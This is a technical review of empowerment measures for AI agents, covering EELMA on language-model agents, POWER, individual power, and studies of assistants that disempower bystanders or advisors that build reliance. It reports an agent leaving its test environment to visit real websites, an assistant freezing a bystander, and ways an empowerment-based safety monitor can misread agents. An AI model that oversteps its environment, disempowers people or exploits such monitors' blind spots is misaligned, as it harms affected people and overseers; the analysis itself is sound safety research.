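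Correct lower bounds can still rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A has 5 bits of empowerment and agent B has 4, but a program finds lower bounds of 3 bits for A and 3.5 for B. Both bounds are correct, but they rank B above A. This might happen because A's skills had less training or its classifier was worse. Ji and colleagues warn that the values from their different methods are not directly comparable, because the methods optimise different quantities and limit their models in different ways.

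Using the same variables, delay, noise, number of candidates and amount of training for both agents removes some causes of a false ranking. The estimates may still fall below the true values by different amounts, since one agent's behaviour may be harder to learn. Comparing the estimates with exact values in a small world can reveal this difference, but it may be larger in a world where the exact calculation is impossible.

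Proving that A has more empowerment than B requires a lower bound for A that is higher than an upper bound for B. The radius formula provides an upper bound, because any choice of the central distribution q gives a maximum distance at least as large as the empowerment. But finding that maximum means searching every future the agent could bring about, including those it has never tried. A learned set of skills isn't enough for this search, because it covers only what the agent has managed to do so far.

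## Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model reads text and replies with text. In a web browser, for example, it reads a description of the page, writes a command such as a click, and then reads a description of the next page. Counting states hardly works here because one situation can have many descriptions and the same wording may never appear twice. Song and colleagues therefore developed EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), which compares what texts mean instead of their exact words. They first released it in September 2025, and the results below come from the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

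### From recorded text to bits

EELMA works from recordings of an agent's runs, each a sequence of observations and actions:

1. The program picks a moment in a run and takes the observation o and the action a.
2. It draws a random delay from a geometric distribution and takes the observation o* that many steps later.
3. A pretrained text encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small network then compresses each embedding to 32 numbers.
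4. The two scoring functions described earlier rate how well o* fits: f sees both o and a, while g sees only o. InfoNCE training uses 256 candidates at a time, with false outcomes from other runs.
5. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

Ê = average of [f(o,a,o*) − g(o,o*)].

Suppose one page makes up 5 per cent of all later observations in the recordings. It follows the current page 50 per cent of the time overall, but 80 per cent of the time when the agent clicks a particular link. The ideal scores are log₂(0.8/0.05) = 4 bits with the click and log₂(0.5/0.05) = 3.32 bits without it. The difference, 0.68 bits, measures how much knowing about the click improves the prediction of that page. The program can average these differences over all the recordings, or over a single state or action.

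The result is effective empowerment, which can be far below the agent's potential empowerment, according to *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. That paper adapted EELMA to continuous robot actions, but the adaptation's maps showed only rough trends.

EELMA also differs slightly from the formula for R given earlier, because its scoring functions don't take the delay as an input. Even with perfect training, it would miss nearly all the information in the example of the machine that alternates between two states.

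### Checks against direct calculation

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two games small enough for empowerment to be calculated directly. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with four boxes. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, moving four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For the direct calculation, a program counted how often each later state followed each action.

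The two methods ranked states similarly, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Estimates were lowest when immovable boxes shut the agent into two squares, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could move the boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, they were lower when all the disks were on one rod. This makes sense because the agent then has two legal moves, compared with three in every other arrangement.

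A small language model then rewrote the observations in varied wording. The table gives the root-mean-square error in bits, compared with a direct calculation on the original wording:

| Method and wording | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| EELMA, original wording | 0.056 | 0.158 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.048 | 0.127 |
| Direct counting, varied wording | 0.302 | 0.438 |

Counting fails because it treats every new wording as a new state. If each state appears only once, with only one action, there is no choice between actions to measure. In the grid, the average estimate from counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011. EELMA avoids this problem, but its error of 0.048 bits is still more than a third of the true average.

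The Tower of Hanoi results are not quite consistent. Another comparison in the paper gives a true average of 0.295 bits and an EELMA average of 0.025 with varied wording, which is 0.27 bits too low. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the average over the same states, so the reported error of 0.127 must come from different runs or a different weighting of states. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets substantially worse in this game when the wording varies. The rewriting model may have contributed to this, since it described one rod as holding "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

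The choice of text encoder also affects the error. In the grid with varied wording, the error was 0.034 bits with the smallest of three encoders and 0.107 bits with an encoder whose weights stayed fixed during training. Two researchers using different encoders could therefore get noticeably different values from the same recordings.

Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge empowerment from a definition and some statistics. They report that its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. But their prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a number of bits, so this comparison doesn't mean much.

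### Reasoning and memory

Song and colleagues also changed the agent while keeping the rules of the game the same. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a four-by-four grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The potential empowerment of each state did not change, because the same moves still had the same results, but the agent made less use of them.

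Memory also increased effective empowerment. In the Tower of Hanoi, it rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits when the agent could see its last three responses. With more boxes or disks, agents used a smaller share of the empowerment available to them. In most of these tests, reward was higher when effective empowerment was higher.

### Web browsing

WebArena is a benchmark of everyday tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues ran four models on a code-hosting site, a copy of the forum Reddit, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. They compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. They report no clear relationship in the online shop and correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 in the other three settings.

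These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The paper presents them as rank correlations, but four models without ties can only give values such as 1, 0.8 or 0.6. The reported range does match the ordinary linear correlations across three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3, whose detailed results the paper lists. The table shows these, along with the correlations for plain success rates:

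| Domain | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit copy | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shop administration | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shop | −0.11 | −0.99 |

With only three points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation as strong as 0.94, positive or negative, about 22 per cent of the time. The correlation of −0.99 for the shop comes from models that succeeded in 29, 24 and 28 of 187 tasks, so a difference of five tasks is enough to produce a nearly perfect correlation. The models are also old, and none completed more than about 17 per cent of the tasks in any domain.

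Pooling all four models and four domains gives 16 points and a rank correlation of 0.39 for EELMA. Simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's pages or actions were, gave correlations between −0.38 and 0.16. EELMA did better than these, but its correlation is still weak.

Song and colleagues suggest that tasks in the shop depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on the Reddit copy but had about as much estimated empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment and visited outside sites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues describe its score as artificially inflated. That is fair if the score is supposed to predict success, but the agent was reaching more of the web, and a safety monitor should detect that.

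### Customer service

In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests by calling software functions. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On the airline tasks, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did discounted reward. However, success rates ranged only from 28 to 34 per cent, a difference of three tasks out of 50.

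On the retail tasks, the order was reversed. All three models failed at least 93 per cent of the tasks, and the smaller ones often made invalid function calls. Different invalid calls produced different error messages, so an observer could predict a lot about the next observation from the action. This is the same problem as with the dial and the notebook, except that here the trivial thing the agent controls is the error message.

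Song and colleagues write in a summary for non-specialists that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance in web browsing and customer service. That claim seems too strong, because the pooled correlation was 0.39 in one setting and the ranking was reversed in half of the other.

### The login test

Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could pick out an action that gives an agent much more access. They turned off automatic login for the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. Their system prompt gave the address of that page, so the agent was using access the researchers had offered it. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

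| Entry typed | Number of entries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 bits |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 bits |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 bits |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 bits |
| All valid entries | 702 | 0.365 bits |
| All invalid entries | 287 | −0.127 bits |

The estimated gap is 0.36 bits for passwords and 0.28 bits for usernames. It is statistically significant for passwords (p < 0.001) but not for usernames (p = 0.32). There were only 22 invalid usernames, so usernames may still matter.

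The overall gap of 0.49 bits comes partly from the mix of entries. Most valid entries are usernames, which score higher whether or not they are valid, while most invalid entries are passwords. If both groups had the same mix as the valid entries, the gap would be 0.31 bits.

#### Why some scores are negative

Suppose half the passwords an agent types are correct. After a correct password, the agent is inside the administration pages at every later reading. After a wrong one, it tries again and is inside at half of the later readings. Overall, it is inside at 75 per cent of later readings.

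- After a right password, the score is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits.
- After a wrong password, the score is log₂(0.5/0.75) = −0.58 bits if the later reading finds the agent inside, and log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit if it doesn't. The average is 0.21 bits.

A single reading can be negative, because the action may have made the outcome that followed less likely. But the true average for an action is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the average of −0.127 bits for invalid entries must come from errors in training or sampling. Song and colleagues attribute it to a lower bound that falls below zero, but the difference between two learned scores isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound. If the error were the same for every entry, the differences between entries in the table would still be correct, but there are no exact values here to check this against.

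In this example, the right password scores higher because the agent can recover from a wrong one. If it had no second chance, the wrong password could score higher. For instance, if 90 per cent of passwords were right and a wrong one locked the agent out permanently, a right password would score 0.15 bits and a wrong one 3.32 bits. The score measures how much an action changes what an observer should expect, even when the change is a loss of access. A monitor that treated every high score as a gain in power would therefore give its strongest warning when an agent locked itself out.

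#### Dividing the credit for a login

An agent needs both the username and the password to log in, but EELMA scores each one separately. Suppose the agent has one try and types each correctly half the time, independently. Together, the two entries provide 0.81 bits of information about whether it gets in. The chain rule assigns 0.31 bits to the username and 0.50 to the password, although both are equally necessary.

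The division of bits between username and password also depends on how often the agent enters valid ones. In the experiment, about 95 per cent of usernames and 48 per cent of passwords were valid. If we round the password figure to 50 per cent, the username gets 0.05 bits and the password 0.95, because an observer learns little from a username that is nearly always valid.

The measured scores show the opposite pattern, with usernames averaging 0.44 bits and passwords only 0.02 over valid and invalid entries. The joint effect can't explain this by itself. One possible reason is that an agent that types the right username has probably found the page with the credentials, so it is likely to type the right password next. The username would then get a high score partly because of what the agent already knew.

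### One task behind many actions

The same problem could affect all of EELMA's results, because an agent's task influences both its early and its late actions. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor. A user tells it to go to one end, left or right with equal probability, and stay there. Its first step shows which end it is heading for. With an average delay of nine steps (γ = 0.9), the first step carries 0.9 bits of information about the agent's later position.

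Now suppose a researcher chooses the first step by tossing a coin, and the agent then carries on with its task. If the step was in the wrong direction, the agent turns round and still reaches the correct end, two steps later. The first step then gives about 0.02 bits of information about where the agent ends up, so nearly all of the original 0.9 bits came from the task.

Song and colleagues say that EELMA uses only observations and actions, not goals, but their Tower of Hanoi and web-browsing prompts include the goal next to each observation. As in the drinks example, adding the goal to the encoded text would remove the false credit but give a perfectly obedient agent a score of zero. The direct calculations in the two games also leave out the goal, because they describe a state only by the positions of the agent and boxes or of the disks. EELMA's agreement with them shows that it estimates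 the right statistic, but not that the statistic measures only the effects of actions.

This could change how to interpret the fall from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when an agent stops reasoning step by step. Without that reasoning, the agent may be guided less by its goal, which would make its early moves less predictive of where it ends up. Its score would then fall even if each move had the same effect as before. Goal-directed behavior could also produce some of the correlation between the score and reward, because an agent that heads for its goal and reaches it does well on both.

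Song and colleagues analyse the actions that agents chose for themselves, so we can't tell from their results how much of EELMA's score comes from the task. A researcher could find out by occasionally randomising an action, as in the drinks example, and comparing the new estimate with the original.

### The assumptions behind the link to reward

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect empowerment to track reward. They adapt a result from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which trains an assistant to increase a person's effective empowerment without guessing what the person wants. For a single agent, the result is

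√E ≤ (β/e) J.

E is effective empowerment, J is the agent's expected reward, β measures how strongly the agent prefers better actions, and e is about 2.718. More empowerment therefore guarantees more reward, although quadrupling E only doubles the guarantee. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Rewards are spread evenly over the states, with no state more likely to be valuable than another.
- Some way of acting gives the agent a chance of reaching every state from any starting point.
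- The agent chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their expected reward.
- The average delay before the later reading is extremely long.

Real tasks don't fit these assumptions well. A shopper usually wants one of a few pages, or a correct answer, and has no use for most other pages. An agent may be unable to undo an order or recover a deleted file. The models in the web-browsing tests averaged only about 14 to 22 steps when they succeeded. An agent that repeatedly calls functions that don't exist is unlikely to be choosing actions by their expected reward.

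Song and colleagues include a bonus for unpredictable actions in J, so J differs from ordinary reward, and an agent could have a positive J without ever completing a task. The theorem also guarantees only a minimum. That minimum is higher for an agent with more empowerment, but one with less may still earn more. So even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would not imply that empowerment ranks agents correctly.

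The proof also depends on the shared cause, the reward function, which influences everything the agent does. After an extremely long delay, the direct effects of the early actions have faded, so those actions predict the later state only through the reward function. They then carry at most as much information about the later state as they do about the agent's goal. In the corridor, as the delay increases, the recorded value approaches 1 bit and the value with a random first step approaches zero. The theorem therefore applies to the recorded value but doesn't support interpreting it as the effect of the agent's actions.

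### Empowerment of a chain of agents

In some systems, several language-model agents pass work along a chain. Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose*, built one that analyses how uncertain inputs affect a simulation. Some agents choose a statistical method, others write the code, a program runs it, and another agent grades the result. The grade then influences the next choice of method.

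The paper defines the system's empowerment as I(A;O|s), where A is the chosen method, O is the result, and s is the problem and the history so far. This is effective empowerment because the formula doesn't take a maximum. The paper reports no values in bits, but uses the idea to argue for checkpoints that compare the meaning of one agent's output with the text it should match. Some checkpoints can send work back for another attempt.

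In one test, a user asked for a method that was not based on Sobol indices, a common way of measuring how much each input matters. The system chose a Sobol method in all six runs anyway. With checkpoints, the code used the Sobol method in all three runs. Without checkpoints, it used a different method in two of three runs, one of which used a method the user had suggested. The checkpoints appear to have kept the code consistent with the system's choice, even though that choice was wrong, but three runs per condition is very few.

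We cannot infer the system's empowerment from this test because the system made the same choice every time, so A carried no information and I(A;O|s) was zero with or without checkpoints. Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues point out that repeating one method makes the value zero, and they include a checkpoint that warns against repetition.

In another test, they replaced a Sobol method with the Morris method before the code-writing stage. Without the relevant checkpoint, the system ran the Morris method and received a grade of 7. With the checkpoint, the grade was 95.17, but the corrected code used a third method instead of the original Sobol method. The comparison uses one run of each version, and the better run's accuracy score of 43.67 exceeds the stated maximum of 35.

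Mutual information would also be a poor test of whether a chain follows its own decisions. Suppose a system chooses equally often among four methods that each give a distinct result, but the code always runs the next method in the list instead of the chosen one, with the first replacing the fourth. I(A;O|s) is then 2 bits, the highest possible value, even though the chosen method never runs. If the code instead runs the chosen method a third of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, I(A;O|s) is only 0.025 bits.

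Empowerment also depends on what counts as a result. Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues tried five methods over 15 attempts in a test with 15 inputs. Apart from some numerical failures, the methods agreed on which inputs mattered. If O is the list of important inputs, the choice of method made almost no difference to it, so the system's empowerment was close to zero. If O includes the full printout, an observer could identify the method from the printout's format, and empowerment would be as high as the variety of choices allows.

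## Whether more empowerment means more power

An agent can have a lot of empowerment over something that doesn't matter to anyone, such as the dial with 1,024 positions. It is also possible for a choice with enormous consequences to be worth very few bits. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) raised both problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they considered penalising AI agents for having too much influence. Such a penalty might stop a cleaning robot from taking a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics.

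### One bit for a million houses

In one example, an agent can press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. Its only choice is whether to press it, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit. In another, somebody writes down everything the agent does. If the agent's sensor reports these notes, every sequence of actions has a distinct result, so empowerment is as high as it can be, although the agent has hardly affected anything. A penalty on empowerment would therefore steer the agent away from the note-taker and towards the button.

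Looking further ahead doesn't help. Let A be the choice of whether to press the button, and let Y be any later reading of anything in the world. Then

I(A;Y) = H(A) − H(A|Y) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ 2 = 1.

This limit doesn't depend on the delay or on what Y includes. Even if Y recorded every light in every house for a year, an observer could learn nothing about the agent's choice except whether it pressed the button.

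If the agent can instead switch the electricity on or off once an hour for a day, its trajectory empowerment is 24 bits. An agent that can do the same with a desk lamp also has 24 bits. The two agents have equal empowerment at every horizon, unless the blackout also changes what the first agent can do next.

Another idea is to measure object empowerment over each house separately and add up the results. The button would then score a million bits and the lamp only 1. However, the total depends on how we divide up the world, and counting rooms instead of houses would make the button's score several times larger. Also, a printer that made a million copies of a one-bit note would score as much as the button.

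The penalty could also backfire. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that can break a vase could reduce its penalty by breaking it now, because it would then no longer have that option.

### POWER and the choice of goals

To measure the ability to achieve a range of goals, Turner and colleagues represent each goal as a reward function R, which gives each state a number. Let V(s,R) be the most discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can expect. Their measure, which they write as POWER, averages over a distribution D of reward functions:

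POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V(s,R) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards at later steps, so the result stays finite however far ahead the agent looks.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a dead end gets the same state's reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, so its POWER is 2/3. With k such states, it is k/(k+1). POWER also correctly ranks the tied and free worlds from the discussion of horizons, with values of 0.65 and 0.67 respectively when γ = 0.9.

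But POWER alone doesn't solve the problem of the button. With these rewards, a permanent choice between light and darkness for a million houses scores 2/3, and so does a permanent choice between on and off for a desk lamp. The button scores higher only if whoever chooses D includes goals for which the houses matter more than the lamp. If the rewards for the two states of the houses ranged from 0 to 1,000,000, the choice would add about 167,000 to the average reward, compared with 0.17 for the lamp.

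Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. If D contains only a goal that rewards a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest possible POWER. They respond by taking any distribution and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. If one state offers a copy of all the useful options available from another, at least as many reassignments give it more POWER than the other state as give it less. This argument counts every reassignment equally, although people who build AI systems don't choose goals at random.

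Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids needing a distribution over goals by not ranking every pair of situations. One situation offers at least as much power as another if it makes available every future that the other does, because an agent can then do at least as well for every possible goal. This rule can't rank a rich person who is housebound against a poor person who can travel, or the button against the lamp switch, because each makes something possible that the other doesn't.

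POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Some choice of lottery ticket would win, but Turner and colleagues don't think this gives a person the power to win. They suggest a version based on the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent can reach any of five permanent end states, but two of them each require one particular action out of astronomically many. With the random rewards above, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy end states scores 3/4, and one that can reach all five scores 5/6. Potential empowerment has the same weakness as ordinary POWER, because it counts all five end states even if the agent would never find two of them.

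### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, let p(g) be the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Then

individual power = log₂ Σ p(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals on the list.

Someone who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of individual power. The exponent ζ on each goal's success probability is greater than 1, so reliable goals count for more than uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

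The probabilities come from a model of how the person would behave, including their mistakes. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With 19 options, they get what they want 53 per cent of the time, and their individual power is 2.40 bits. With 100 options, they succeed only 17 per cent of the time, and their individual power falls to 1.51 bits. Empowerment would rise from 4.25 to 6.64 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options.

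Individual power differs between the button and the lamp switch if the list of goals is detailed enough. Suppose a million houses are lit and a desk lamp is off, and the list includes both states of each house and both states of the lamp. The current state already satisfies 1,000,001 goals. The button makes another million attainable, which adds 1 bit, while the lamp switch makes one more attainable, which adds about a millionth of a bit. But if all the houses are grouped as a single item, the button and the switch each add 0.58 bits.

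### From individual power to empowerment

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. Suppose a person draws a goal G at random from N equally likely goals, and an observer watches the resulting sequence of states, ξ. Goal revelation is the information that ξ gives the observer about G. It fits into a chain:

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ|s) ≤ I(A → ξ|s) ≤ Cₙ(s).

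The last two quantities are the directed information from the person's actions to the states and the person's closed-loop empowerment. B(s) is a minimum that follows from individual power:

B(s) = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N−1), where e = 1 − 2^(individual power)/N.

Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The formula applies when individual power is at least zero, and B(s) is zero when it is negative.

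B(s) can't exceed goal revelation because an observer can guess that the person's goal is whichever one they attain. If no sequence of states satisfies two goals, this guess is right whenever the person succeeds, so it is wrong at most a fraction e of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower bound on the information needed to guess that well. With two goals, each attained 90 per cent of the time, B(s) is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

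Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information, because the goal affects the states only through the person's actions. The directed information can be larger, since people's actions also vary for reasons unrelated to their goals. The directed information can't exceed closed-loop empowerment, which is its maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's own.

The chain puts B(s) below empowerment, but individual power itself can be higher than empowerment. Suppose one action always leads to X, and another leads to X or Y with equal probability. With ζ = 1, a person who wants X succeeds every time and one who wants Y succeeds half the time, so individual power is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Empowerment is only 0.32 bits, because X can follow either action.

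### Bits that don't help anyone reach a goal

Each quantity in the chain can be large when the one before it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four goals, a board of seven switches and three time steps. A robot decides whether the person can control the switches or the goals. If it enables the switches, the person can flip any one of them or do nothing at each step, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. But none of the person's goals involves the switches, so the person can't attain any goal. If the robot enables the goals, the person can reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits of empowerment.

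A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless board. It would make the same choice if empowerment were measured only from the final state, because the board can end in 64 arrangements (6 bits), whereas if the robot enables the goals, there are only five final states (2.32 bits).

Their other example shows that a person can reveal a goal without attaining it. An interface has a 90 per cent chance of delivering the result the person asks for, and otherwise fails. Someone then rewires it so that asking for either of two results produces the other. Goal revelation doesn't change, because an observer can still work out which result the person wanted, but the person never gets that result.

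| What responds to the person | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven irrelevant switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Four goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Two goals, correct wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Two goals, swapped wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% |

Swapping the wiring doesn't change empowerment either. This is right in one sense, because a person who noticed the swap could ask for the opposite result and regain control. Individual power drops because it is calculated from a model of what the person would actually do, and this person hasn't noticed the swap. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well the model predicts the person's behavior.

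Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations without either of these problems, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B(s) 0.274. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, about twice the average empowerment.

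The same state scored highest on empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of the environments, and on goal revelation and B(s) in 41.8 per cent. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2 per cent of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare it to a coin flip. When the measures disagreed, their top states often scored highly on both. The state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. But agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and real environments have far more of both, including many outcomes that nobody wants.

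### Influence through other people

A person or an AI agent can also have power by changing what other people believe and decide. Song and colleagues say that empowerment doesn't capture this indirect influence. They also point out that more options don't always help, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

The definition of empowerment allows for indirect influence. If a manager acts on an agent's report, the manager is part of the agent's environment, and a sensor could detect the result. But EELMA uses only what the agent observes during a run, so it would miss a decision the manager made the next day.

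Counting such decisions raises the problem of the button again. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot which of two products to buy, and it gives them all the same answer. Each person follows the advice 10 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. Changing the recommendation would switch about 100,000 purchases, but the chatbot's empowerment is at most 1 bit over all the purchases together and 0.007 bits over a single buyer.

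Oberman's model adds the possibility that advice changes how much people rely on it. Let ε be the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

ε′ = (1−δ)ε + η(1−ε),

where η is how much the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε starts at 0.1, η is 0.1 and nothing fades, ten messages raise ε to 0.69. In the shopping example, the chatbot's empowerment over one buyer would then be 0.37 bits instead of 0.007. These ten messages could all recommend what the person would have done anyway, so a check on each message's immediate effect would find nothing.

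The length of the interaction can matter a great deal. In one of Oberman's examples, an advisor receives a reward when the person approves of its answers. The advisor's best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16.

Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee for each possible goal, whatever the advisor says. Suppose someone wants a particular one of two products but follows the advice 30 per cent of the time. The worst advice is to buy the other product, so the person can guarantee only a 70 per cent chance of getting the one they want. If the advisor can recommend anything the person could do, relying on the advice more never improves this guarantee for any goal. Oberman's model doesn't include people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, or advice that changes what they want.

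### When helping one person disempowers another

Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each moved towards goals, which reappeared elsewhere once reached. Boxes could block their way, and the assistant could move the boxes.

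Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind received any reward for the bystander's empowerment. Afterwards, the researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its value when the assistant acted at random. They used 100 random layouts for each type of assistant and counted the layouts in which the bystander was worse off:

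| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two kinds of training was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant's reward already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

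The definition counts any decrease in the bystander's empowerment, however small. Random error alone would therefore give a rate of about 50 per cent for an assistant that made no real difference, so rates near that level are hard to interpret. The 96 per cent rate is much clearer. The baseline also matters, because an assistant acting at random may sometimes free a bystander. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was.

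The number of bits lost may also be a poor measure of the harm. In another layout, an assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, so the bystander could not reach it. If the bystander could still reach the other 24 cells, their long-horizon empowerment would fall by only 0.06 bits.

In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts tested. This share was much higher than in the main experiment, so these layouts may not have been typical. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The objective also requires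 the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which would be difficult in a crowded place.

### The case for a measure without goals

The alternatives to empowerment avoid some of these problems by using more information. POWER requires a distribution of goals, while individual power requires a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. Changing the list changes the result, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for individual power could manipulate the choice of goals.

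When people's goals are known, records of outcomes can provide a more direct check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another minimum for goal revelation from how often people attain their goal and how often they would do so by chance. If there are ten equally likely goals and people attain theirs 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance, the minimum is 1.97 bits. But it is also above zero if people never get what they want and always get something else on the list, so a monitor should check the success rate too.

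Measuring empowerment requires none of these goal labels, which helps when nobody knows what an agent might try to do. Song and colleagues argue that tests with fixed goals can miss an agent that pursues something else. In their web tests, valid passwords and visits to outside websites raised EELMA's scores, although nobody had labelled either as important. Despite their objections, Amodei and colleagues also found it encouraging that such a simple measure could capture a very general idea of influence.

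This makes empowerment better for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what is safe. An unexpected rise may mean that an agent has gained access to a new system or only found a new way to produce error messages, and someone can check the record to find out which. A low value doesn't show that an agent is safe, because one of its few available actions may be dangerous. Developers therefore still need a separate list of known dangerous actions, however few bits those actions add to empowerment.
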